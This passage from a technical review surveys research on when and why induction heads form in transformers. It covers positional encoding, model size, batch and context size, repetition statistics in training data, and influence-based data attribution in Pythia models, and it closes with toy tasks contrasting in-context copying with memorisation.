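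Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should acquire it, and deeper models with smeared keys might acquire it sooner. They also predicted that if induction heads are only one of several causes, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than their counterparts without smeared keys.

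The result for deeper models is the most informative about how induction heads form. These models could already do induction without the smeared key, so it gave them only a shortcut. Since induction heads formed earlier with the shortcut, part of the usual delay must come from having to build a useful previous-token head in one layer before, or together with, the induction head that uses its output in a later layer.

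Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as weak for large models, where the change makes less difference and one mechanism could replace another later in training. The smeared key may also help with things other than induction, because it lets any head take the preceding token into account, for example to recognise a stored two-word phrase. Copying may therefore not account for all of these models' improvement in predicting from context.

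### Position information

A previous-token head must find the position just before its own, so it depends on how the model represents token order. Position vectors like GPT-2's allow both versions of the induction circuit, but rotary attention allows only the version that uses a previous-token head.

Even for that version, the type of positional encoding affects how well the head forms. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, compared two-layer transformers with absolute encoding, which gives every position its own vector, and relative encoding, which represents the distance between two positions. They used artificial sequences in which some trigger tokens always have the same successor, just as "Kedavra" follows "Avada" in a text about Harry Potter.

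With absolute encoding, the head must learn separately that position 2 goes with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on. Wang and Sato start from an earlier theorem by Bietti and colleagues about a simplified training procedure with one gradient step per weight matrix. Leaving out small terms, the strength of the link between positions $t$ and $t-1$ after that step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t}\;P(\text{the first trigger is at position } t-1).$$

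The factor $1/t$ arises because attention is at first spread evenly over all $t$ tokens so far. Links late in the sequence are therefore weak. With relative encoding, the head learns one link to the previous token and uses it throughout the sequence, so the link's strength doesn't depend on position.

Their experiments are consistent with this. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the model with absolute encoding failed to attend to the previous token at most of the positions beyond 128, while the model with relative encoding had learned over 90% of the links it needed. In another test, both models trained on sequences of 128 tokens and then received sequences of 256. The absolute model's first-layer attention score was 0.55 over the first 128 positions and 0.20 over all 256, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for the relative model.

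These are very small models, and GPT-2 does learn to use its whole context. But the result affects how to interpret the usual prefix-matching test. That test repeats 50 random tokens, so it covers only the first 100 positions, where a model with absolute encoding does best. A high score doesn't guarantee that the head works later in the text.

With relative encoding, the head in this set-up learned its link separately for each token in the vocabulary, so it didn't work for tokens outside the training distribution. The absolute model could still attend to the position before such tokens.

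Wang and Sato construct a three-layer transformer that can also do induction without position encoding. The model still has some information about order because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Wang and Sato do not claim that training would find this construction.

### Does a larger model form them earlier?

Olsson and colleagues found the phase change in the same training window at every model size, although their snapshots of the large models were too sparse to rule out a twofold difference in timing. Aoyama and colleagues also found that model size had no significant effect.

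Baherwani, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used the public Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each trained from different random starting weights. They gave each model a short prompt and looked for the first checkpoint at which its top prediction for the next token was correct. In their copying task, the prompt contains a string, then the same string again without its last token.

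The point in training when a model succeeded varied widely between versions of the same model, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Some of the small models never succeeded, but all ten versions did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the three groups dated different events. Aoyama and colleagues dated the appearance of heads, Olsson and colleagues dated a change in the average loss, and Baherwani and colleagues dated a correct answer to one particular prompt. A correct answer requires the circuit to outweigh everything else that affects the prediction, which could take longer in a small model even if its heads formed on time. In the task closest to the definition of induction, completing "atten" with "tion" after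 the word had already occurred, the ability appeared rather early even in the smaller models.

Dates also differed between prompts of the same kind, so Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt at a time. The dates are imprecise because checkpoints after step 1,000 are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is nearly the length of the whole phase change in Olsson's small models. Two models that form induction heads a billion tokens apart could easily get the same date. The study therefore gives good evidence that larger models become *reliable* at copying sooner, but much weaker evidence about when their first induction head forms.

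Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns between two checkpoints, one from just before a model first succeeded and one from when it did. They inserted the later pattern into the earlier model one head at a time, leaving its other computations unchanged. They then selected the 16 heads whose transplants helped most, excluding heads that had only shifted attention to the first token. Transplanting these 16 patterns together closed the performance gap between the checkpoints. In the copying task, one of the heads had acquired a previous-token pattern and another a copying pattern, and the model needed both.

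So the earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. The test is somewhat generous, because the heads were selected as the best of many on the same prompt. The best heads were partly different for other prompts. In the 410-million-parameter model, the sets of 16 for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets.

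### Heads, dimensions and context length

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the right attention patterns sooner because each head learns its pattern more or less independently, so having more heads makes it more likely that one of them learns the right one. They tested this on two artificial tasks where the correct pattern is known, since ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern.

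In the linear map task, a sequence starts with 16 random bits. Each of the next 16 bits is the parity of three of those bits (1 if an odd number of the three are 1). The choice of three differs for each output bit but stays fixed throughout training. The model must learn which bits to attend to, after which the arithmetic is easy. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this with long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. At the drop examined closely, two heads changed from nearly even attention to the correct pattern for one output bit.

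The other task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Each sequence follows one of up to 256 rules, and the model has to infer the rule from the earlier rows. The attention pattern is simple, but the relevant cells lie further back in the sequence as the rows get longer.

- **Context length.** In the automata task, longer rows multiplied the length of the plateau. With 512 cells per row, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length.
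- **Number of heads.** Adding heads of a fixed dimension lowered the final loss on both tasks.
- **Head dimension.** With the total width fixed at 128, a model with 128 heads of dimension 1 still learned the linear map quickly. On the automata task it was much slower than a model with fewer, larger heads, probably because a head there needs room to carry information about the rule.
- **Depth.** Extra layers made the linear map harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. On automata with many rules, extra layers helped.

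The bonus experiment is the strongest of these, because it changes only where the heads attend and the plateau almost disappears. The experiments on head count fit the idea of independent searches but don't test it directly. In both tasks the correct positions are the same in every sequence, whereas an induction head must attend to positions that vary from text to text. Baherwani and colleagues say that induction heads may behave differently.

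In a smaller experiment, they trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data, either strings of matched brackets or patterns from neural cellular automata, before ordinary text. Both kinds of data made the "atten"–"tion" type of repetition appear earlier, even after counting the extra training tokens. This result is preliminary because each condition had only four random starts and the timing varied so much between them. None of these models learned the copying task within 5,000 steps, and the researchers suspect a change of training text is the cause.

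### Models without standard attention

Baherwani and colleagues also trained models that move information between positions in other ways. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned mixing of positions that doesn't depend on the tokens. It learned the linear map about ten times as efficiently as the transformer but did worse on the automata. Its advantage on the linear map probably wouldn't carry over to induction, where the position to copy from depends on the tokens. Several other alternatives, including Mamba and RWKV, did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

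Poor results on those tasks don't mean such models can't do induction. Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a running state that it updates at every token and that later tokens can read. Before each update, a convolution combines the current token with the few before it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for the induction mechanism in a trained Mamba with 130 million parameters and compared it with a Pythia model of similar size. They replaced activations along chosen paths through the network with activations from an input in which a different token followed A, then measured how far the logit of the correct token B fell.

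The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most, and the state in layer 20 contributed less. The important information entered the layer 17 state at the position *after* B. In "Clara Voss left", the convolution combines "Clara" and "Voss", and the state takes in the pair at "left". When "Clara" appears again, the model retrieves "Voss" from the state. The convolution could in principle supply the pair at "Voss" itself, and Wang and colleagues have no explanation for the one-position delay.

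The convolution does the job of the previous-token head. It is also a little like the smeared key, because it gives every layer the neighbouring tokens without relying on a head in an earlier layer. If coordinating two layers causes much of the delay in transformers, Mamba might learn induction earlier or more gradually. Wang and colleagues studied only trained models, so their work can't show whether it does. They describe the similarity between the two circuits as qualitative.

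## Training-data experiments on language models

Induction heads are useful only where text repeats, so the training text should affect when they form and how strong they become. To test this, researchers keep the architecture fixed and change the text or how much of it goes into each weight update. Aoyama and colleagues did both in work they first posted in November 2025.

They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, each on a billion tokens of English web text. Most models had 50 million parameters and two layers of eight heads. Others had 125 million parameters and 12 layers, or 350 million and 24 layers. They saved 30 checkpoints per model, the earliest at 250,000 tokens. To date the formation of induction heads, they fit a line with bends to the best head's prefix-matching curve and take the first bend, where the rise begins, as the *emergence point*. The slope after that bend measures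 how fast the head gets stronger.

### Batch size, context size and repetition

The batch size $B$ is the number of sequences used in each weight update, and the context size $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Each update therefore uses $B \times C$ tokens.

With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, each increase in batch size from 4 to 512 made the heads emerge after fewer updates. Batch size had no consistent effect on the slope. The runs with the largest batches ended with weaker heads, probably because those runs were short. At a batch size of 512, a billion tokens is only about 1,900 updates, and the heads take about 800 to start forming.

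With the batch size fixed at 16, longer contexts also moved the emergence point earlier and made the rise steeper. No induction heads formed at contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. A head with only four positions to choose from will often attend to the right one by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to beat chance at the 1% level, a head would need a score above 0.72 at 4 tokens, 0.35 at 8 and 0.16 at 16.

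Counted in tokens, the effect reverses. Larger batches and longer contexts mean fewer updates before the heads form, but more text.

A longer context also contains more repeated word pairs, which could explain the steeper rise. More than 95% of 16-token chunks of the training text contain no repeated pair. To separate the two effects, the group held batch and context size constant and varied the share of chunks with at least one repeated pair. They chose which natural chunks to keep, since deleting repeats from a text would break its grammar. When only 30% of chunks contained a repeat, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition gave a steeper rise and a higher final score, but the emergence point didn't change significantly.

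The evidence for the second half of that result is weaker than for the first. It comes from seven runs, in which induction heads tended to form earlier with more repetition (the correlation between repetition and the emergence point was −0.64, p = 0.12). That could easily be too few runs to detect a moderate effect on timing.

### A formula for when formation starts

Aoyama and colleagues then fit a formula for the number of updates $U$ before the emergence point:

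$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

Multiplying by the $B \times C$ tokens in each update gives the number of tokens:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Induction heads therefore form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens when the batch size doubles, and after 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens when the context length doubles. The fit uses 35 models, including six public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size did not significantly improve the prediction, though Baherwani and colleagues' copying test seemed to contradict this.

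For $B = 16$ and $C = 1024$, the two powers are about 5.7 and 13.9, so

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.7 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens},$$

or about 2,800 updates. The group repeated six of their configurations with two more random starts each. The table converts their averages into tokens and sets them beside the formula.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed | Tokens, formula |
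|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

The errors are mostly modest for a formula with three fitted numbers. Across all 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986. This somewhat overstates how well the formula works, because both counts contain the factor $B \times C$, which varies about 4,000-fold between runs. Even a formula that gave every run the same number of updates would correlate well. In a harder test, the formula is fitted on four fifths of the models and used to predict the number of updates for the rest. It then explains between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on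 which models are left out. The formula has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all of the group's own runs.

For Pythia, with $B = 1024$ and $C = 2048$, the formula gives about 0.82 billion tokens, or 390 updates. Aoyama and Wilcox had put the phase change in these models later, at 2 billion tokens. The formula estimates when the rise starts, while their threshold marks a point partway up it. Xu's measurements on Pythia 1B fit this reading, since the score of the head that later became the strongest was only beginning to rise at about 1 billion tokens. The formula was fitted partly to Pythia models, so their agreement with it isn't an independent test.

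### Where longer contexts stop helping

In the table, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the observed number of updates by only about 10%, compared with the 35% the formula gives. In another series, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the largest contexts delayed formation.

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context helps by adding tokens to each update and by adding repeated pairs. It also makes the right position harder to find, because there are more wrong ones and the right one may be further away. If the two benefits level off, this difficulty would eventually outweigh them. They present this account as plausible but haven't tested it.

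Experiments on artificial tasks isolate the third effect. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied tasks in which a model must pick out the one relevant token in a sequence, and found that longer sequences delay learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads in a controlled task. It attributes the delay to the distance to the relevant item, so text in which items recur close together behaves like a shorter context. Both sets of researchers could lengthen the sequence without adding the repetition that comes with longer stretches of real text. Their results therefore probably don't contradict the web-text results, but they mean the formula may hold only while longer contexts still help.

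Earlier formation of induction heads doesn't always give a better model. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Larger batches made the heads form earlier but gave a higher loss after the same billion tokens of training.

### How often, and how reliably, pairs must repeat

Aoyama and colleagues replaced a crude measure of repetition, the count of chunks that contain a repeat, with two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. *Reliability* is the share of those recurring tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

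Frequency measures how often a model could use an induction head, and reliability measures how often the head would be right. In the eight-token sequence "Clara Voss left because Clara Voss was late", two tokens recur, "Clara" and "Voss", so the frequency is 2/8, or 0.25. The second "Clara" is followed by "Voss" again, but the second "Voss" is followed by "was" instead of "left", so the reliability is 1/2.

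To control both frequency and reliability, the group generated artificial text. They counted how often each token followed another in the web corpus, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and sampled new 64-token sequences from those statistics. In the second half of each sequence, they forced repeats to occur at chosen rates. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities.

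There is a clear boundary between the combinations of frequency and reliability that produce induction heads and those that don't. Heads form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values are swapped, even though both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs ($0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$). In the text without heads, copying the earlier successor is wrong nine times out of ten. A head that copies would mostly raise the loss, so there is little training pressure to form one.

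Fitting a smooth curve to the 60 scores gives the boundary as

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378},$$

where $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ the reliability at which the predicted prefix-matching score reaches one half. At a frequency of 0.1, the reliability has to be about 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.01 about 0.89. Some heads form slightly below the line, for example at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

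These numbers don't apply directly to natural text. The group measured an average frequency of 0.46 and an average reliability of 0.14 in 1,024-token sequences from the web corpus, where the formula would require a reliability of 0.21. In 64-token sequences, the average reliability was 0.07 and the required value 0.30. Induction heads formed at both lengths anyway. One likely reason is that the artificial text repeats all tokens at the same rate, while in real text some tokens, such as the pieces of a surname, are almost always followed by the same token as before. Copying can therefore work nearly every time for a small group of tokens even when the average reliability is 0.07. The group say it is an open question whether a uniform rate is a sensible imitation of language.

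Reliability also differs a lot between corpora. The Pile, the collection of mixed sources on which Pythia was trained, has an average reliability of 0.54 at 1,024 tokens, almost four times that of the web corpus. The tokenizer matters too, because a smaller vocabulary breaks more words into pieces and so creates more repeated pairs.

In a last set of experiments, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the statistics of real text with artificial ones and varied three properties:

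- whether each token affects which token comes next
- whether tokens fall into categories, meaning groups with similar successors, as nouns or verbs have
- whether all tokens are equally common, follow a bell curve, or follow Zipf's law, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare

When the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9, heads formed whenever tokens affected their successors, regardless of categories or the frequency distribution of tokens. When both were 0.1, heads never formed. Categories and the token distribution mattered only near the boundary between these outcomes. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in text that had both categories and a Zipfian distribution, the combination closest to real language. This result comes from a single cell in a grid of small runs, so it is weak evidence about what helps when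 repetition is scarce.

When models were trained on text where tokens influenced their successors only through forced repeats, prefix-matching scores stayed low even at the highest repetition rates, but logit attribution and accuracy showed that some of the models had learned to copy. This remains unexplained, though these models may copy by a different mechanism, which a study that used only prefix matching would miss.

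### Tracing a head to its training samples

Experiments on generated text can show which statistics are enough for induction heads, but not which documents in a real corpus cause them to form. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), an earlier study of real documents, searched a corpus for pairs of phrases with a similar structure in the same text and replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. It then continued training existing models on the damaged text, because retraining from scratch would have been too expensive. The starting models could already learn from context, so this design tests whether they lose that ability, and losing it may work differently from acquiring it.

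Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which they first posted in January 2026, intervened while the heads were forming. They began by estimating how much each training sample helps a chosen head. The estimate uses an *influence function*, a statistical tool for predicting how a model would change if one sample counted slightly more in training:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

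Here $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, and its gradient $\nabla L(z)$ shows how an update on that sample would push the head's weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse accounts for the same push moving some weights much further than others. The function $f$ measures how well the head does induction by how much it adds to the logit of the token to be copied in repeated random sequences. The product is positive when the sample pushes the head toward better induction. Chen and colleagues restricted the calculation to the weights of the one head, which makes it feasible to compute but leaves out any indirect help from a sample, such as improving the previous-token head.

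The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of its loss, which is clearly not true while induction heads are still forming. The scores are therefore best treated as educated guesses, and the real evidence comes from the retraining experiments.

Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters) with the original settings and data order, saving checkpoints much more often while the induction heads were forming. In the 14-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from updates 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 highest-scoring ones. They then either blocked those samples from affecting the weights or inserted extra copies of them. Blocking delayed or weakened the heads, and inserting copies made them form sooner. Blocking or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. In all cases the heads' scores eventually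 reached similar levels, so the selected samples mainly affected the speed of formation. The same interventions worked for previous-token heads.

The most influential samples are highly repetitive, and often not ordinary prose. They include LaTeX, program code, database rows, XML files that list colour settings, and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total positive influence. Samples selected for one induction head also strengthened the others, so they seem to support induction generally.

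Repeated pairs apparently explain only part of why the selected samples help. Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched the selected samples in repeated pairs and triples, entropy, and subject area, and it helped less. Selecting samples only for their effect on where the head attends also worked less well than including their effect on what it copies. The study doesn't identify what matters in these samples besides how often pairs repeat.

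The group also had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples and write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 0.05 in all four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. Patterns taken from the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns did.

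The interventions also changed when in-context learning improved. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, and this score improved sooner when the heads formed sooner and later when they formed later. However, the extra samples could have improved prediction from context in ways that didn't involve the heads. Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier intervened on the heads instead of the data, adding a penalty to the loss for attention to the positions that prefix matching requires. This kept prefix-matching scores close to zero and also worsened in-context learning. The two interventions have different possible side effects, so their agreement makes a direct link between induction heads and in-context learning more likely in small models.

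### What "steady accumulation" explains

Chen and colleagues divided training into blocks of 100 updates and found influential samples spread evenly across them, even though induction heads form suddenly. They also replaced the influential samples between updates 1,400 and 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and these worked too. Even when they blocked a random 95% of samples within the formation window, induction scores kept rising. They conclude that heads form by *steady accumulation*, in which the data constantly pushes the model toward induction and the sudden change comes once the model has seen enough tokens.

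This even spread rules out the explanation that an unusual stretch of text triggers the phase change. That explanation was possible in Olsson and colleagues' experiments, where all models saw the same texts in the same order. An even spread is expected if training text arrives in random order, since repetitive documents will then be spread evenly too.

The idea of a critical number of tokens fits poorly with the batch-size experiments. In the runs in the table above, formation began anywhere between 21 and 426 million tokens, depending on the batch and context size. Blocking 95% of samples is similar to reducing Pythia's batch size from 1,024 to about 51. If formation depended only on the number of tokens, the remaining formation should take 20 times as many updates. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives a factor of about three, since $20^{0.37} \approx 3$, which makes it easier to understand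 why a rise was still visible inside the window. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes whole runs, not a change of batch size partway through.

A constant incentive from the training data doesn't by itself explain why the change is sudden. If the head responded in proportion to that incentive, its score would rise in a straight line from the start. Something in the model must instead produce a plateau followed by a steep rise. The softmax accounts for part of this curve, as the earlier arithmetic on attention scores showed. The dependence between the two heads may also contribute, since neither helps with induction until the other works. Changing the training data can speed up or slow down this process, but the experiments don't show which step causes the plateau.

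### From small runs to large ones

The evidence for cause and effect is good in small models, because the researchers changed one thing and retrained the model. The largest models they retrained had 350 million parameters for batch size and context size, 50 million for repetition, and 160 million for removing individual samples. Above 350 million, Aoyama and colleagues had only the larger Pythia models, which were all trained with the same batch and context size, so they couldn't check whether the exponents stay the same. Frontier models are far larger, and no one has published comparable retraining experiments on them.

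The formula predicts a start at about 390 updates for every Pythia model, but in the 14-million-parameter model that Chen and colleagues retrained, the steep rise ran from about 1,200 to 2,000 updates. That model is smaller than any used to fit the formula, so the claim that size doesn't matter may not hold below some size.

Tracing samples takes less compute than retraining. Chen and colleagues scored training samples for their influence on induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively. The top samples were still repetitive, but more loosely, such as lists of drug names that differ by a letter or tables of months and figures. Retraining would be needed to find out whether removing these samples delays the heads.

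The effects of removing data may also be harder to interpret in larger models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the interventions changed no head's induction score by more than about 0.1, and most heads' scores moved in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped doing induction, while other heads became stronger. If this compensation increases with model size, removing data from a large model could change which heads do induction with little effect on how well the model does it.

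## When small models learn from context and when they memorise

Researchers can rarely tell from experiments on real text whether a model copied a repeated name from the context or recalled it from its weights. Small artificial tasks let them distinguish the two strategies, because they control how often each one gives the right answer.

### Copying a label or recalling it

A training sequence in these tasks contains several items, each followed by its label, and ends with a query item whose label the model has to give. If the context contains an item of the same class as the query, the model can copy the label that follows it, which is induction with the item as A and the label as B. If every class keeps its label throughout training, the model can also store each class's label in its weights and ignore the context.

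During training both strategies give the same answers, so researchers build test sequences on which they differ. Suppose a class always had the label 412 in training:

| Test sequence | Answer from copying | Answer from recall |
|---|---|---|
| A new class, with label 1 in the context | 1 | None |
| The familiar class, with its label swapped to 1 in the context | 1 | 412 |
| The familiar class, missing from the context | None | 412 |

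Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* to study which properties of training data lead to in-context learning. They took their items from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence had eight labelled images and a query, and they trained a 12-layer transformer for 500,000 steps.

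In the copying test, the model saw two characters it had never seen before, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The test compared only the model's outputs for those two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the recall test, the query's character did not appear in the context, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

### Which data favour copying

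Chan and colleagues first varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to recur in a sequence once it has appeared. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times among the eight labelled images. A second class also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the group drew all images at random from 1,600 classes, so the query's class appeared in the context in only about one in 200 sequences. The share of bursty sequences therefore determines how often copying can work. As that share rose, the models got better at copying and worse at recall.

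With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Copying is one procedure that works for every class, whereas recall needs a separate association for each. More classes also mean fewer examples per class, but this isn't the whole explanation, because the model with 1,600 classes memorised more slowly even after the same number of examples per class. The group then rotated and flipped the images to get 12,800 classes, which favoured copying further. (Some characters look the same after a flip, so one image could carry two labels, and this may have contributed.)

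Varying a class's label between sequences also favours copying. Chan and colleagues gave each class several possible labels and chose one at random to use throughout each sequence. If a class has four equally likely labels, a model that has memorised all four will pick the right one only a quarter of the time, while copying the label from earlier in the sequence works every time.

The group compared classes made of one identical image, classes with added pixel noise, and the full set of 20 drawings by different people. To their surprise, more variation within classes led to more copying and less recall. Variation also makes copying harder, since the model must recognise two different drawings as the same character, but it hurt memorising more. A theoretical analysis, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), fits this reading. In it, variation within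 classes reduces the gradient that reaches the induction circuit, while burstiness increases it in proportion to the number of matching items.

So variation should help copying only when the model is otherwise likely to memorise. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) found a case where variation hindered copying. A three-layer model trained on bursty sequences of images and labels formed no induction heads until the sequences also contained exact copies of items.

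### Learning both strategies

In all of these experiments, every class was equally common, and no model kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then made some classes much more common than others. Under a Zipfian distribution, the probability of the class with rank $x$ is

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}},$$

where a larger exponent $\alpha$ means more skew. With 12,800 classes and $\alpha = 0$, the models only copied. With large $\alpha$ they recalled the common classes and lost the ability to copy. At $\alpha = 1$ they did both well.

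The class frequencies may explain this. The ten most common classes make up 0.08% of draws at $\alpha = 0$, 29% at $\alpha = 1$ and 94% at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 1$, a few classes appear often enough for the model to memorise them, but most draws still come from thousands of rare classes. Copying is the only practical strategy for these, and the models did not memorise them at any exponent. At $\alpha = 2$, rare classes appear too seldom for copying to be worth learning.

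Natural languages have an exponent close to 1, which makes the result suggestive, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up. The result is also weaker on a harder version of the test, which considers the model's answer over all possible labels instead of just the two in the context. Models trained at $\alpha = 1$ scored lower on new characters in this version because they often gave a label that wasn't in the context, though they still did better than chance.

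### When the induction head appears

Chan and colleagues measured their models' answers without measuring the attention heads. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced their findings in a network small enough to examine, with two attention layers of one head each and an MLP that chooses the label. Each item is a list of 63 numbers scattered around the centre of its class. Each sequence has eight labelled items, and there are 32 possible labels. Reddy started with 1,024 equally common classes and one matching item per sequence, changed one property at a time, and trained six networks from different random starts in each condition.

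| Property increased | Copying | Recall | Reddy's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching items per sequence | Better | Worse | More examples in the context speed up copying |
| Number of classes | Better | Worse | More classes slow down memorising |
| Variation within classes | Better | Worse | Harder classes slow down memorising |
| Frequency skew, up to an exponent of 1 | Good | Good for common classes only | Common classes reward recall, rare ones reward copying |

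When the context never contained a deliberate match, the network memorised the classes perfectly. It therefore had enough capacity to memorise in the other conditions too, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it learned to copy instead. Reddy suggests that the network learns both strategies independently at different speeds, and that whichever reduces the loss first leaves little for the other to improve.

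Reddy's network always ended up recalling if any of its training sequences were not bursty, because copying alone can't bring the loss to zero when some queries have no match. This seems to conflict with the results of Chan and colleagues, whose models copied even though 10% of their sequences were not bursty. But some of those models drifted from copying to recall as training went on, so their copying may have been a stage that Reddy's smaller networks passed through quickly or skipped.

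To see when the circuit forms, Reddy added sequences in which every item belonged to a new class with a random label, so only copying could work. When these made up 80% of the sequences, accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped to nearly perfect. In the slow phase, the network had learned only to pick one of the eight labels in the context, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, the first layer began to attend to the previous token and the second layer began to attend from the query to the correct label. These are the two halves of the induction circuit, and they appeared together in all six runs. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that the same circuit also formed in a single phase in its own version of the task.

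The slow phase seems to matter. When Reddy used only as many labels as each sequence contained, guessing among the labels in the context no longer helped, and the network didn't reliably learn to copy. (Reddy's reduced mathematical model offers an explanation for this and for the jump.)

Models can solve the task without the circuit. Chan and colleagues could not get recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to copy in any run, and concluded that architecture matters as well as data. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) later found that networks built only from MLPs learn Reddy's task from context about as well as transformers, so the recurrent networks' failure doesn't show that a model needs attention.

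### How many tasks it takes

The effect of class number raises the question of whether there is a point at which a model stops memorising. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for one in a task where the two strategies have exact formulas. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples of the relation

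$$y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \text{noise},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a hidden list of eight numbers, and the model must predict $y$ for the next $\mathbf{x}$. Each $\mathbf{w}$ counts as one task, and training draws from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

A model that has memorised the set of $M$ tasks can average them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. No strategy has a lower training loss. The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates $\mathbf{w}$ from the examples alone and so also works for tasks outside the set.

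An eight-layer transformer trained on few tasks behaved as if it had memorised them and did badly on new ones, while one trained on many made predictions close to those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold between these behaviours by giving the models more data without adding tasks. More data moved the predictions away from ridge regression when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was lower in a smaller model, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered it.

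The obvious explanation is that the model runs out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested this with a simpler version of the labelling task that puts each item and its label into a single token, so one attention layer can match and copy without a previous-token head. With 100 labelled items per sequence, the network memorised when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 different items, and copied when it had far more.

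Capacity didn't set this threshold. Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP part separately and found that it could memorise sets of 500 to 50,000 items if it had enough time. The time it needed grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$ for $K$ items. The time to learn copying grew in proportion to $N$, the number of labelled items per sequence, because the right one is harder to find among many. If the faster strategy wins, the threshold $K^*$ lies where the two times are equal:

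$$(K^*)^{0.7} \propto N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}.$$

The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the number of labelled items multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Near the threshold, the random starting weights determined the outcome. Most of the roughly 250 runs either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

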